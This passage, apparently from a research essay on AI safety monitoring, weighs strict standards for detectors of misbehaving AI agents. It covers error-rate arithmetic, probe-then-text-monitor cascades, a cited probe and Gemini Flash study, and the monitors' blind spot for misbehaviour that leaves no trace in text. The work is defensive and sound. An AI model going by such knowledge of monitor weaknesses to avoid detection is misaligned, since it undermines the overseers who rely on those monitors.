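Strict requirements could lead a team to throw away useful detectors. In finance, factors that failed a strict correction went on to earn returns, and Zheng's admission gate rejected most real strategies when their signals were weak. A safety team with few transcripts of misbehaviour might likewise reject the only detector that would warn it of a serious problem.

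The third level requires the team to know the detector's error rates, but it doesn't require those rates to be low. A detector with only 20% recall can qualify if the team has measured that figure well. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would catch 20 of the 100 bad transcripts in a million and raise 100 false alarms, so about 17% of its flags would be correct. That is nearly three times the share for a detector with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

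A weak detector can also select transcripts for closer review. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and a probe that takes little compute, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, passes what it flags to a text monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, together they catch 72 of the bad transcripts with about 500 false alarms. The text monitor alone would catch 80 with about 10,000 false alarms, and would have to process all million transcripts instead of about 50,000. In practice the errors will overlap, so the gain will be smaller. The text monitor also can't confirm misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

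Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this arrangement in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The researchers also found the best settings by varying the thresholds on test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one quantity. The saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, because a combination did at least as well as Flash in their test at about a fiftieth of the cost.

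The objection is strongest when a detector is the only available protection against a severe harm and the team has too few examples to bound its recall. Waiting for better evidence could be more dangerous than acting on a weak signal. The team can choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false, such as pausing an agent until someone has reviewed what it did, and collect evidence from each case. But the absence of alarms still isn't a reason to remove other safeguards.
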